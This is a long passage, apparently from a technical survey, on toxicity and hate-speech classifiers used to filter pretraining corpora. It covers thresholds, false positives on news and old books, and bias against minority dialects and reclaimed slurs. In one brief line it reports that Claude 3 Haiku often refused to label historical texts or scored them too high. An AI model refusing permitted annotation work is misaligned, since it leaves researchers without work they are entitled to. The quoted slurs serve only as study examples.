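A builder can at least recruit varied labellers, keep their separate votes and recalculate the threshold for different groups. If it is 0.6 for one group and 0.9 for another, choosing a threshold partly means choosing whose judgment to follow, and the documentation should describe it that way.

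### Dolma

Dolma is one of the few corpora whose builders have published both the thresholds they tried and their reasons for choosing one. Soldaini and colleagues trained two FastText classifiers on Jigsaw's Wikipedia talk-page comments and called them "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). Both names are misleading. They trained the "hate" classifier on comments labelled toxic, insulting, threatening or hateful, so it detects toxicity in general. They trained the "NSFW" classifier on comments labelled obscene, and they warn that it does not detect sexual content as such.

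They ran both classifiers on each sentence of their web pages and found that most scores were close to 0 or close to 1. They compared a threshold of 0.4, which removed about 6% of the content, with one of 0.0004, which was meant to catch anything even slightly toxic and removed about a third.

Small test models generally did better on the more strictly filtered text, but the team chose a threshold of 0.4 to keep more data. Their filters for quality, duplicates and toxicity flagged mostly different text, so with the stricter, lower threshold, the combined removals would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. They planned to start with more web pages next time and filter more strictly.

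(The corpus's datasheet says that the 0.4 threshold marked only 1.01% of the data for removal. The two figures may cover different classifiers or different stages of the work.)

Soldaini and colleagues also checked whether the toxicity classifier treated varieties of English differently. They took comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries, kept the countries with more than 50,000 comments, and plotted the share of each country's comments that the classifier flagged at a range of thresholds. The shares for any two countries differed by less than five percentage points at every threshold, and Soldaini and colleagues concluded that there was little or no bias.

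That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If the classifier flagged 2% of comments from one country and 6% from another, the gap would be under five percentage points, but the filter would remove three times as large a share of the second country's comments. The test also relies on the assumptions, which the team acknowledges, that people in each forum live in that country and that commenters are equally toxic across forums. It cannot detect unequal treatment of groups within a country.

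The team suggests that any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would give similar results, because so few scores fall in between. The exact choice therefore matters less, but moving the threshold also does little to reduce false positives, since almost any setting would remove an acceptable sentence that scores 0.99.

### Thresholds in recent corpora

Several recent open corpora have no toxicity threshold or reuse an older filter. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, removes adult sites with a block list of web addresses. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, reuses Dolma's two classifiers. Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, mostly follows the rule-based steps of another web corpus, DCLM. The threshold *Olmo 3* (2025) gives for those steps, 0.65, is for identifying English text.

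| Source | What the threshold applies to | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldaini and colleagues (Dolma) | Each sentence's score from two classifiers | Above 0.4 | Removed 5.5% to 7.3% of web text |
| *Apertus*, kept by Xu and colleagues | Each document's rank within its language | Top 5% | Removed 5% of documents, with some collections exempt |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* (Portuguese) | Each document's toxicity score, in whole numbers | Above 3 | Set aside 0.8% of documents |
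| *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Hindi) | Each document's toxicity score, in whole numbers | Above 3 | Set aside 0.6% of documents |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Each document's harm score, in whole numbers | 3 or more | Flagged 4.7% of documents and kept them |
| *From Data to Device* (German) | Each document's ratio of profane words | 0.005 | Removes the document |
| *CuratorKIT* | Highest of six Detoxify scores for each example | Below 0.1 and above 0.5 | Accepts, rejects or asks a larger model |

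Thresholds cannot be compared across classifiers, because a 3 from one and a 0.4 from another are on different scales. The share of text removed is more informative, and it ranges from 0.6% to about 7% among the corpora that removed flagged text. Some of that difference reflects how much toxic text each corpus contained, but much of it probably comes from the builders' choices, since the Dolma team could have removed about five times as much from the same pages.

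Makers of commercial models have published less. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the documentation of leading models for their 2024 paper. They found that Google had named Perspective as the toxicity classifier for PaLM 2 but had not given the threshold or the unit of text it scored. For GPT-4, OpenAI had said only that it used word lists and its own classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies.

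## Why filters trained on comments fail on news and other formal text

A classifier and threshold that work well on comments can fail on newspaper articles. KLUE's builders noticed this and left three news sources unfiltered, but did not explain what had gone wrong. The table lists five likely causes, each with an invented example in formal prose.

| Cause | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
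| Different vocabulary and greater length | "The drug retarded tumour growth in mice." | False positives, and false negatives where contempt is expressed in unfamiliar words |
| Much less hateful text | "The council has extended the library's opening hours." | More false positives for every correct deletion |
| Harmful words quoted or reported | "The court heard that he had called his neighbours vermin." | False positives |
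| Topics that the classifier associates with abuse | "Police found the bodies of three migrants near the border." | False positives |
| Bias through framing or omission | "Police arrested a Somali man for shoplifting on Tuesday." | False negatives |

Almost any classifier would not flag the sentence about the library, but a news corpus has so many sentences like it that even rare false positives lower precision, as in the earlier base-rate example.

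The report about the shoplifter may be accurate. It is evidence of bias only if the newspaper mentions the origin of foreign suspects but not of local ones, and a classifier that scores one article at a time cannot detect that pattern. Raising the threshold would keep more court reports in the training text, but it would not remove this kind of bias.

### Unfamiliar words and long documents

Classifiers handle words poorly when those words were rare in their training data. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* cites a test in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the harmful Wikipedia comments that classifiers missed and 43% of the harmful tweets they missed. Formal text contains words that are rare in comments, such as legal terms and outdated names for ethnic groups. Classifiers can also flag harmless text when a familiar word has a different meaning. For example, "retarded"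 is usually an insult in a comment but a technical term in a medical paper.

Word lists have the same problem. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues searched large corpora for toxic language with both a word list and a classifier. The word list ranked a collection of academic papers as the most toxic corpus, while the classifier ranked a different one highest. Researchers writing about medicine or prejudice have good reasons to use words on such lists. Academic papers are also long, which makes them more likely to contain a listed word. The average paper in S2ORC, an academic collection in the study, has about 5,300 tokens, compared with about 420 for the average web page in C4.

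Reading only the start of each document avoids some of these false positives but misses anything hateful further down. *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (2022) looked for offensive language in news articles with a classifier trained on Twitter and Gab posts. The classifier could read only 512 tokens, so the researchers used the start of each article and assumed that the key information would be there. News reports often put their main facts first, but an offensive quotation can appear anywhere.

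### Topics mistaken for abuse

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed how easily a classifier can learn a topic instead of abuse. One of the six public datasets it studied, Waseem, contains about 16,000 tweets labelled for sexism and racism. Its creators had searched for subjects likely to attract abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about women as football commentators. Words such as "football" and "announcer" therefore appeared almost only in abusive tweets.

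Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. The classifier may also have learned the style of a few writers, because a single account posted 99% of the dataset's racist tweets.

News covers many subjects that attract abuse. If most of the comments about migration in a training set are hostile, the classifier will probably associate the word "migrant" with hostility and give high scores to ordinary reports about migration.

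The harmless examples in the training data can also mislead a classifier. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that too many of the harmless comments in a dataset from Wikipedia's talk pages were about topics specific to the site. Removing those topics made classifiers more accurate on other datasets and no less accurate on Wikipedia comments. Comments about editing an encyclopedia give a classifier very little information about what a harmless report of a murder trial looks like.

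### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers usually test a hate speech classifier on held-back examples from the dataset they trained it on, which share its topics and often its authors. A different dataset provides a harder and more realistic test. Wiegand and colleagues ran this test with all six datasets, after reducing the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive". Their classifier was FastText and their Wikipedia comments came from Jigsaw's collection, both of which Dolma's filters also use.

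| Tested on | Abusive posts with an openly abusive word | F1 after training on Wikipedia comments | F1 after training on Waseem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 77% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Tweets, close to a random sample | 76% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Usenet and other messages | 65% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Yahoo! posts and other web text | 51% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Waseem | 44% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Facebook posts | 33% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

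The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments did nearly as well on the random tweets, where most abuse also contained abusive words. It did much worse on the three datasets where about half or more of the abuse was implicit. Hatred in formal prose is also likely to be implicit, so the classifier may do poorly on news too.

Other studies found similar losses. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* describes two in which F1 fell by about 30 points on a new dataset. In a third, which used BERT, the loss ranged from 2 to 30 points depending on the pair of datasets. The review lists 15 datasets used in such tests, and none consists of news articles. The two from news outlets, Fox News and *The Globe and Mail*, contain readers' comments.

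Training on more varied data helps. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined 13 datasets containing 83,230 English tweets. They first trained BERTweet, a language model for tweets, on the single dataset that gave the best average result. The model had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on that dataset's test tweets but only 0.13 on tweets about prejudice against East Asians, and it averaged 0.58 over 12 datasets. Training on a mixture of all the datasets, with no more tweets than before, raised the average to 0.69. Training on the whole collection, which was eleven times as large, raised it only to 0.70.

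Variety in the training data therefore mattered much more than quantity. But Antypas and Camacho-Collados kept only text from Twitter, so even their most robust classifier was not trained on edited articles.

Classifiers also score lower when the test data defines abuse differently from the training data. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a set of English tweets labelled as offensive or not. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on English tweets from another dataset, MLMA. They attribute the drop to the labels, because OLID's mostly cover swearing and direct insults, while MLMA's also cover indirect discrimination without swear words.

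The result is worse than it sounds because about 88% of the MLMA tweets were offensive, so labelling every tweet offensive would have given a macro-F1 of 0.47. Changing the language as well lowered the score further, to 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic.

The problem also appears in Portuguese. In *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), classifiers trained on general social media abuse failed on hate directed at minorities, and classifiers trained on hate directed at minorities failed on general abuse. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor results on new datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors. Its researchers trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote in the voices of invented people. One of these classifiers had an F1 of 0.90 on hate speech written by language models and 0.71 on posts written by people, so classifiers trained on artificial examples may work best on text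 that is also artificial.

### Quoting hate speech and using it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are greedy" uses those words to make a hateful claim, while a historian who writes "The claim that Jews are greedy dates from the Middle Ages" only mentions the claim. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish the two. They paired hateful statements with experts' rebuttals, which often repeated some of the hateful wording.

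| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained further on the ToxiGen dataset | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The test was small, and most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 percentage points. Still, every reply argued against hate, and Perspective flagged about one in five.

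Quotation marks seemed to make the problem worse. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of the others. Judging by the percentages, only seven replies had quotation marks, far too few to rely on, but a separate test on misinformation showed the same pattern (25% and 10%). Reporters and courts routinely quote word for word, and Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who do so tend to repeat harsher language.

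News may be even harder to classify than these replies. In the misinformation test, models made fewer mistakes when a reply strongly condemned the claim, with words such as "lies" or "fake". Reporters usually attribute a hateful remark to the speaker without condemning it, so the surrounding text contains fewer clues for a classifier. HarmFormer had similar trouble with pages that reported harm.

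Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors by explaining the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, showing it examples and telling it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

### What researchers have measured on news sites

Studies of hate speech on news sites often examine the comments. For *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* (2020), Zannettou, ElSherief and colleagues collected 125 million comments on 412,000 articles published between July 2016 and February 2018. People had linked to these articles on Reddit or 4chan's political board.

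To choose a classifier, three of the researchers labelled 100 random comments. Perspective's ordinary toxicity score had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.84. Its "severe toxicity" score, which is less sensitive to swear words, had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.52. The researchers chose severe toxicity because they cared more about precision. The three labellers agreed only weakly with each other, with a kappa of 0.39.

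The share of hateful comments ranged from 0.9% at the *New York Times* to 15.3% at both the *Times of Israel* and the conspiracy site Infowars. Differences in moderation probably explain some of this range. The researchers did not score the articles for hate, so these figures can't serve as base rates for articles. They cite another study of US news sites, which found racial slurs in the comments but not in the articles.

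In a count of word types, articles where more than 10% of the comments were hateful had the most words for anger, anxiety and religion. This fits the idea that classifiers confuse topic with abuse. Hateful comments are more common under articles on certain subjects and probably repeat some of the articles' vocabulary, so a classifier trained on the comments can learn to associate those words with hate.

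*Digital Guardians* (2025) tests GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on reader comments from German newspapers, but not on the articles. It gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for Perspective's threshold in research. A builder who used that range to filter the articles would be relying on a recommendation that nobody had tested on them.

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test on articles in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They had people rate the civility of American news and compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. They concluded that Perspective and similar models were inadequate for news, partly because the models linked incivility with words that are common in news, especially words for social groups. They warned that researchers who used such scores on news would probably reach wrong conclusions.

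However, incivility differs from hate speech, and a civil article can be deeply prejudiced. None of these studies measures how many acceptable news articles a hate speech filter would delete at a given threshold, or how many hateful ones it would miss. A builder who needs those numbers has to label a sample of news. There is even less evidence about bias through framing and omission, because labelers would have to judge an outlet's choices across many articles.

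### Old books and scanned newspapers

Historical text has most of these problems at once. Arnett and colleagues built their filter for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and periodicals from the 18th and 19th centuries. Many of the texts came from scanned pages, and the software that converted the scans into text often misread letters or ran columns together.

The public web-text classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried first gave a score of 0.99 to both a newspaper report about a man who attacked his mother with a razor and a Bible passage about food laws and tithes. They suspect that the passage's archaic language was unlike the text the classifier was trained on. A French text recording a church bell's inscription, mostly in capital letters and with scanning errors, scored 0.97.

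For their own classifier, they defined five kinds of harm, each scored from 0 to 3: discrimination by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion, and by disability, and violence or abuse. Text that describes prejudice or violence objectively, such as neutral reporting, scores 0.

People labelled only 10 or 15 texts (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers used these labels to write instructions for a language model and to choose among three candidates. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to label a text or scored it too high, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the human labels, so the researchers used it to label two million samples in nine languages.

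Bias in formal prose is hard even for people to score. In one newspaper report, four drunken Native American men wreck a grocery shop. The annotators wrote that the report contributed to an offensive image of Native Americans and mentioned race unnecessarily, yet they gave it a 0 for bias about race and origin. They gave a 3 for gender bias to an article recommending exercise to keep women slender. With so few examples, such inconsistencies could easily have affected the instructions for all two million labels.

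Arnett and colleagues then trained Celadon, a small encoder with a separate output for each kind of harm, on about 640,000 of these samples. On another 133,000 samples, its accuracy was 80% for violence and between 93% and 98.5% for the other four. The researchers warn that these figures are misleading because most texts score 0. A classifier that gave every text a 0 for disability would be right about 98% of the time. When weighted to account for the rare higher scores, accuracy was between 70% and 75%. Llama also produced the test labels, so even these figures measure agreement with Llama rather than with human judgments.

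Celadon's advantage is speed. It scored 100,000 samples in five minutes on one graphics processor, while Llama needed almost three and a half hours. Arnett and colleagues therefore use Celadon to find suspicious texts and Llama to read them. What happens to a text depends on the total of its five scores:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the text as it is |
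| 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 | Keep the text and have Llama add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the text without the toxic content |

Llama doesn't receive Celadon's scores, so they cannot influence its output. If it detects nothing toxic, it can note this in the warning or return the text unchanged. The method can therefore correct Celadon's false positives, and it never removes a text completely.

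The researchers set lenient thresholds because historical text is scarce and they considered overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection. But adding up the scores treats text with one extreme prejudice more leniently than text with several milder ones. A pamphlet that openly promotes hatred of one race and calls for violence against it could score 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for everything else. Its total of 6 would trigger only a content warning.

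### Choosing a remedy for each genre

To correct a filter's errors on a particular genre, the builder has to know which texts belong to it. That is easy if the texts came from a newspaper's archive, but a general web corpus has to be sorted by genre first.

| Remedy | Helps with | Does not help with |
|---|---|---|
| A separate threshold for the genre | A lower base rate | Harmless text that scores as high as hateful text |
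| Retraining on labelled text from the genre | Vocabulary and topics, and polite bias if the labels cover it | Bias that appears only across many articles |
| A large language model that reads flagged text | Quotation, reporting and misleading topics | Harmful text that the classifier did not flag |
| Human review | Nearly all the causes | Corpora too large for people to read |
| No filter | All false positives | Any harmful text |

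A separate threshold for formal text is the easiest remedy, but it works only if hateful articles score higher than ordinary ones. When a classifier gives a Bible passage a score of 0.99, any threshold high enough to keep the passage would remove almost nothing.

Retraining addresses the problem more directly, but hateful examples are hard to find in news. If toxic text is as rare as it was among KLUE's headlines, labellers would have to read about 180,000 headlines to find 500 toxic ones. Harmless examples are much easier to collect. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random posts that contain the words that mislead the classifier, such as "football", because nearly all of these posts will be harmless. A builder could also add ordinary reports about crime, war and migration, after checking that a sample of them is harmless.

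The labels also have to match the filter's purpose. *Detecting Toxicity in News Articles* (2019) uses Bulgarian articles with labels for hate speech, but it also counts fake news, sensationalism, defamation and conspiracy theories as toxic. A filter trained on all these labels together would remove a lot of text that isn't hate speech.

Retraining on a small sample can also damage a classifier. When Ren and colleagues trained theirs on 500 English tweets from MLMA, its macro-F1 on MLMA rose only from 0.431 to 0.510. On OLID, the original dataset, it fell from 0.795 to an average of 0.435, with three runs ranging from 0.25 to 0.69. Training on a larger mixture of old and new data gave 0.51 to 0.54 on MLMA and lowered the OLID score by only three or four points. A builder who keeps separate classifiers for comments and news can ignore damage to the original task, but the unstable results are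 still a reason to use more than 500 examples.

The best remedy for errors caused by quotations and misleading topics is to have a large language model check the articles that the first classifier flags, because it can follow instructions about how a writer uses a phrase. This is affordable because the classifier flags only perhaps 5,000 articles out of 100,000. The language model cannot find polite bias in articles that the classifier missed, and lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more of them would increase the cost.

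People can review every item in a benchmark, as KLUE's annotators did with the headlines. In a large corpus, they can instead read a few dozen articles from each of the largest outlets and drop any outlet that regularly publishes hatred.

After such a check, leaving the remaining news unfiltered is a sensible default. The exemption should not cover every site that calls itself news, since that would include sites like Infowars. Biased articles from respectable papers will stay in the corpus, but a filter trained on comments would probably have kept most of them anyway.

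## Why classifiers give higher scores to text about or by minority groups

A group's name can mislead a classifier, just as a topic like football or migration can. People who write abuse online often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier trained on their comments can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse and give high scores to harmless text about the group. Text written by members of a group can also get high scores because the people who labelled the training data may have misread a dialect, or a joke between friends, as offensive.

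### Group names as signs of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines an early toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score. It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), and a classifier that labeled every comment containing the word toxic would be right about most of them.

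Civil Comments has a milder version of the same imbalance. Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 21% for transgender people, 14% for women and 8% for all comments. A toxicity classifier trained on such data can rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless, an example from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg et al., 2019).

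To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap for a group's name, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They filled the gaps with about 50 terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since each term appears in the same sentences, a difference in error rates must come from the term. They summarised the differences in one number:

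false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for that term|

To correct this, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. Article text is nearly always harmless (they checked 1,000 examples and found that 99.5% were), so it needed no further labelling. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic texts among those containing it down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they made another version with the same number of random passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

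| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing the terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

(Differences for 50 terms cannot add up to more than 50, so these totals probably cover all ten training runs. The average gap per term would then have fallen from about 15 percentage points to about 11.)

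The remedy barely reduced overall accuracy, but it removed less than a third of the differences in false positives. The template sentences are not written like encyclopedia articles, so the classifier must have learned more than just to treat such articles as harmless.

### Measuring how far a group's scores shift

False positive rates depend on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that do not, so a builder can compare classifiers before choosing one. They divide the test comments into those that mention a group and the rest, which they call the background, and calculate three kinds of AUC:

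subgroup AUC = P(toxic group comment scores higher than acceptable group comment)

BPSN AUC = P(toxic background comment scores higher than acceptable group comment)

BNSP AUC = P(toxic group comment scores higher than acceptable background comment)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. BNSP is the reverse. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier does poorly at telling abuse of the group from harmless mentions of it. A low BPSN AUC predicts false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC predicts false negatives.

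A further measure, the average equality gap, compares comments that have the same label. For acceptable comments it is

negative average equality gap = ½ − P(acceptable background comment scores higher than acceptable group comment)

A gap of 0 means neither set tends to score higher. A gap of 0.5 means every acceptable comment about the group scores higher than every acceptable comment that isn't about it. The positive gap is the same calculation for toxic comments.

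Borkan and colleagues used Dixon's template sentences to apply these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective. Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data between the two versions.

| Word in the sentence | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
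| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

More often than not, the first version of the classifier gave an acceptable sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence without the word. Among sentences containing the word, it separated toxic from acceptable ones well, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But it scored both kinds too high, so no single threshold could work for sentences with the word and sentences without it.

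By the sixth version, the shift was smaller but almost as consistent. A negative gap of 0.47 for "gay" means that an acceptable sentence without the word scored higher than an acceptable sentence with it only 3% of the time.

Jigsaw's classifier was more biased on real comments than on the templates. The newer version was better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra examples, but hardly better across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among short comments, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those groups.

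### Labellers who misread a dialect

Many African Americans, though not all, speak African American English, as do some other people. Speakers of the dialect understand both "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday" as harmless, but Perspective gave the first a score of 0.95 and the second 0.06. Neither sentence names a group, so a list of identity terms would not reveal the problem.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the higher scores to the labels in the training data. They took two widely used sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

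Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The one trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The other flagged 26.0% and 4.5% of the non-abusive tweets in these dialects as abusive. When Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive as a white author's. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

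The gap was much smaller for hate speech labels, and it was reversed for one classifier. The first classifier wrongly labelled 0.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 3.8% of white-aligned tweets. The second wrongly labelled 1.7% and 0.8%, respectively. A filter that acts only on a hate speech label may therefore harm this dialect less than one that uses a general toxicity score.

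The problem goes beyond these two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested Unitary's toxic-bert classifier and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

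### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Some groups use slurs against them as friendly or proud names for themselves, as many LGBTQ people do with "queer". In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with other slurs from a list of eight.

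Six gender-queer annotators, two per sentence, judged whether each sentence would be harmful if written by a member of the group and if written by an outsider. They found 15.5% of the sentences harmful from a member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. A classifier that reads only the text has to give a sentence the same score in both cases, so it will misclassify many sentences at any threshold.

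Some sentences clearly show that the author belongs to the group, for example by saying "us". On 464 such sentences, Detoxify's precision was 0.04 and Perspective's was 0.08. These figures make the classifiers look worse than they are, because hardly any of the sentences were harmful. The reported recall values are consistent with a total of only 15 harmful sentences. If that is right, Detoxify wrongly flagged roughly half of the harmless sentences and Perspective nearly a fifth. The test was also harder on Detoxify, because Dorn and colleagues had chosen tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic.

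The same two classifiers caught less than half of the sentences that would be harmful if an outsider wrote them. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would also remove even more harmless sentences.

### One threshold and two false positive rates

Suppose a corpus contains 950,000 acceptable sentences in standard English and 50,000 in a minority dialect, and that a classifier using the same threshold for both wrongly flags 2% of the standard English sentences and 6% of the dialect sentences.

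| | Standard English | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly removed per million acceptable sentences | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Left in the corpus | 931,000 | 47,000 |

The overall false positive rate is 2.2%, so a builder who checks only that number will not notice the gap. The dialect's share of the acceptable text falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

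Deleting a whole document for one flagged sentence does far more damage. If each document has 20 sentences and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the filter deletes 33% of the acceptable documents in standard English and 71% of those in the dialect. The dialect's share then falls from 5% to 2.2%.

A small shift in scores can produce this gap. If the scores of acceptable text follow a bell curve, raising the dialect's scores by half a standard deviation increases its false positive rate from 2% to 6%. Raising the threshold for deletion would keep more text in both varieties but widen the ratio between their false positive rates. At a threshold that cuts the rate for standard English to 0.2%, the rate for the dialect would be about 0.9%, more than four times as high.

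### What the remedies cost

Dixon and colleagues showed that adding harmless examples to the training data barely affects a classifier's accuracy, but other ways of balancing the data can reduce it. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained classifiers on Civil Comments and then on a balanced set. The balanced set had 50,000 comments of each of four kinds: toxic or acceptable, with or without a mention of a group.

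Before balancing, their best classifier wrongly flagged 3% of the comments that mentioned a group and 1% of the others. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged 11% and 6%. The ratio between the two rates fell from three to less than two, but the filter would have deleted nearly four times as many harmless comments about groups. Half of the new training set was toxic, which pushed all the scores up, and the researchers kept the threshold at 0.5. A higher threshold would probably have kept some of those harmless comments.

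Balancing also helps only the groups it covers. Reichert and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned a group, assuming none were toxic. It flagged 6.9% of them, and Perspective flagged 10.3%. Perspective's mistakes included a tweet in memory of Holocaust victims. The new classifier didn't flag that tweet but did flag good wishes for Ramadan, probably because its training data had few comments about religion.

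Two other remedies change the group words. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, swapped gender words in the training data, but only in examples they had identified as being about a man or a woman. This reduced bias about as well as swapping throughout, sometimes better, and added less text. Garg and colleagues tested "blindness", which replaces all group names with the same marker, so that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" get the same score. However, the classifier can then no longer recognise a stereotype that is hateful only because of the group it is about.

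Separate thresholds can correct a shift in scores without retraining. In the invented corpus, raising the dialect's threshold until its false positive rate is also 2% saves 2,000 acceptable sentences. Suppose the dialect text also contains 500 harmful sentences, and the filter caught 80% of them at the old threshold. If the scores of harmful and acceptable sentences follow bell curves of the same width, recall falls to about 63%, and about 80 more harmful sentences stay in the corpus. The builder saves about 24 acceptable sentences for each extra harmful one left in, which is worthwhile for anyone willing to lose at most four acceptable sentences to remove one harmful one.

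Raising the threshold for an identity term lets through more abuse for some groups than for others. In the sixth version of Perspective, toxic sentences containing "gay" scored higher than other toxic sentences (a positive gap of 0.35), so a higher threshold for that word would miss little extra abuse. Toxic sentences containing "bisexual" did not score higher than other toxic sentences (−0.05), although acceptable ones scored high (a negative gap of 0.41). A higher threshold for "bisexual" would therefore be more likely to let abuse through.

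Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires the builder to know which group each text is about or by. A word list can find many mentions of a group. Dialect is harder to identify, because corpora seldom record who wrote a text, so a program has to infer the dialect from the words.

The most direct remedy for dialect errors is better labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". That share fell to 33.1% when workers were told the tweet's likely dialect and how it was linked to the author's race, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

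About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The study had no ratings from speakers of the dialect to check the answers against, and it did not train a classifier on the new labels. Labellers who speak the dialect would not have to guess, but they are harder to find, and the builder has to pay for a new set of labels.

### Language models as judges

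Large language models can take context into account, which should help with group names and dialect. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show some improvement, but the problem remains.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services during 2024 and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. In one test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 texts, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

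Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared older tools with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. The harmless ones resembled hate speech because they mentioned groups, quoted hate to oppose it, or contained swear words or reclaimed slurs. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. These are the results for English:

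| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
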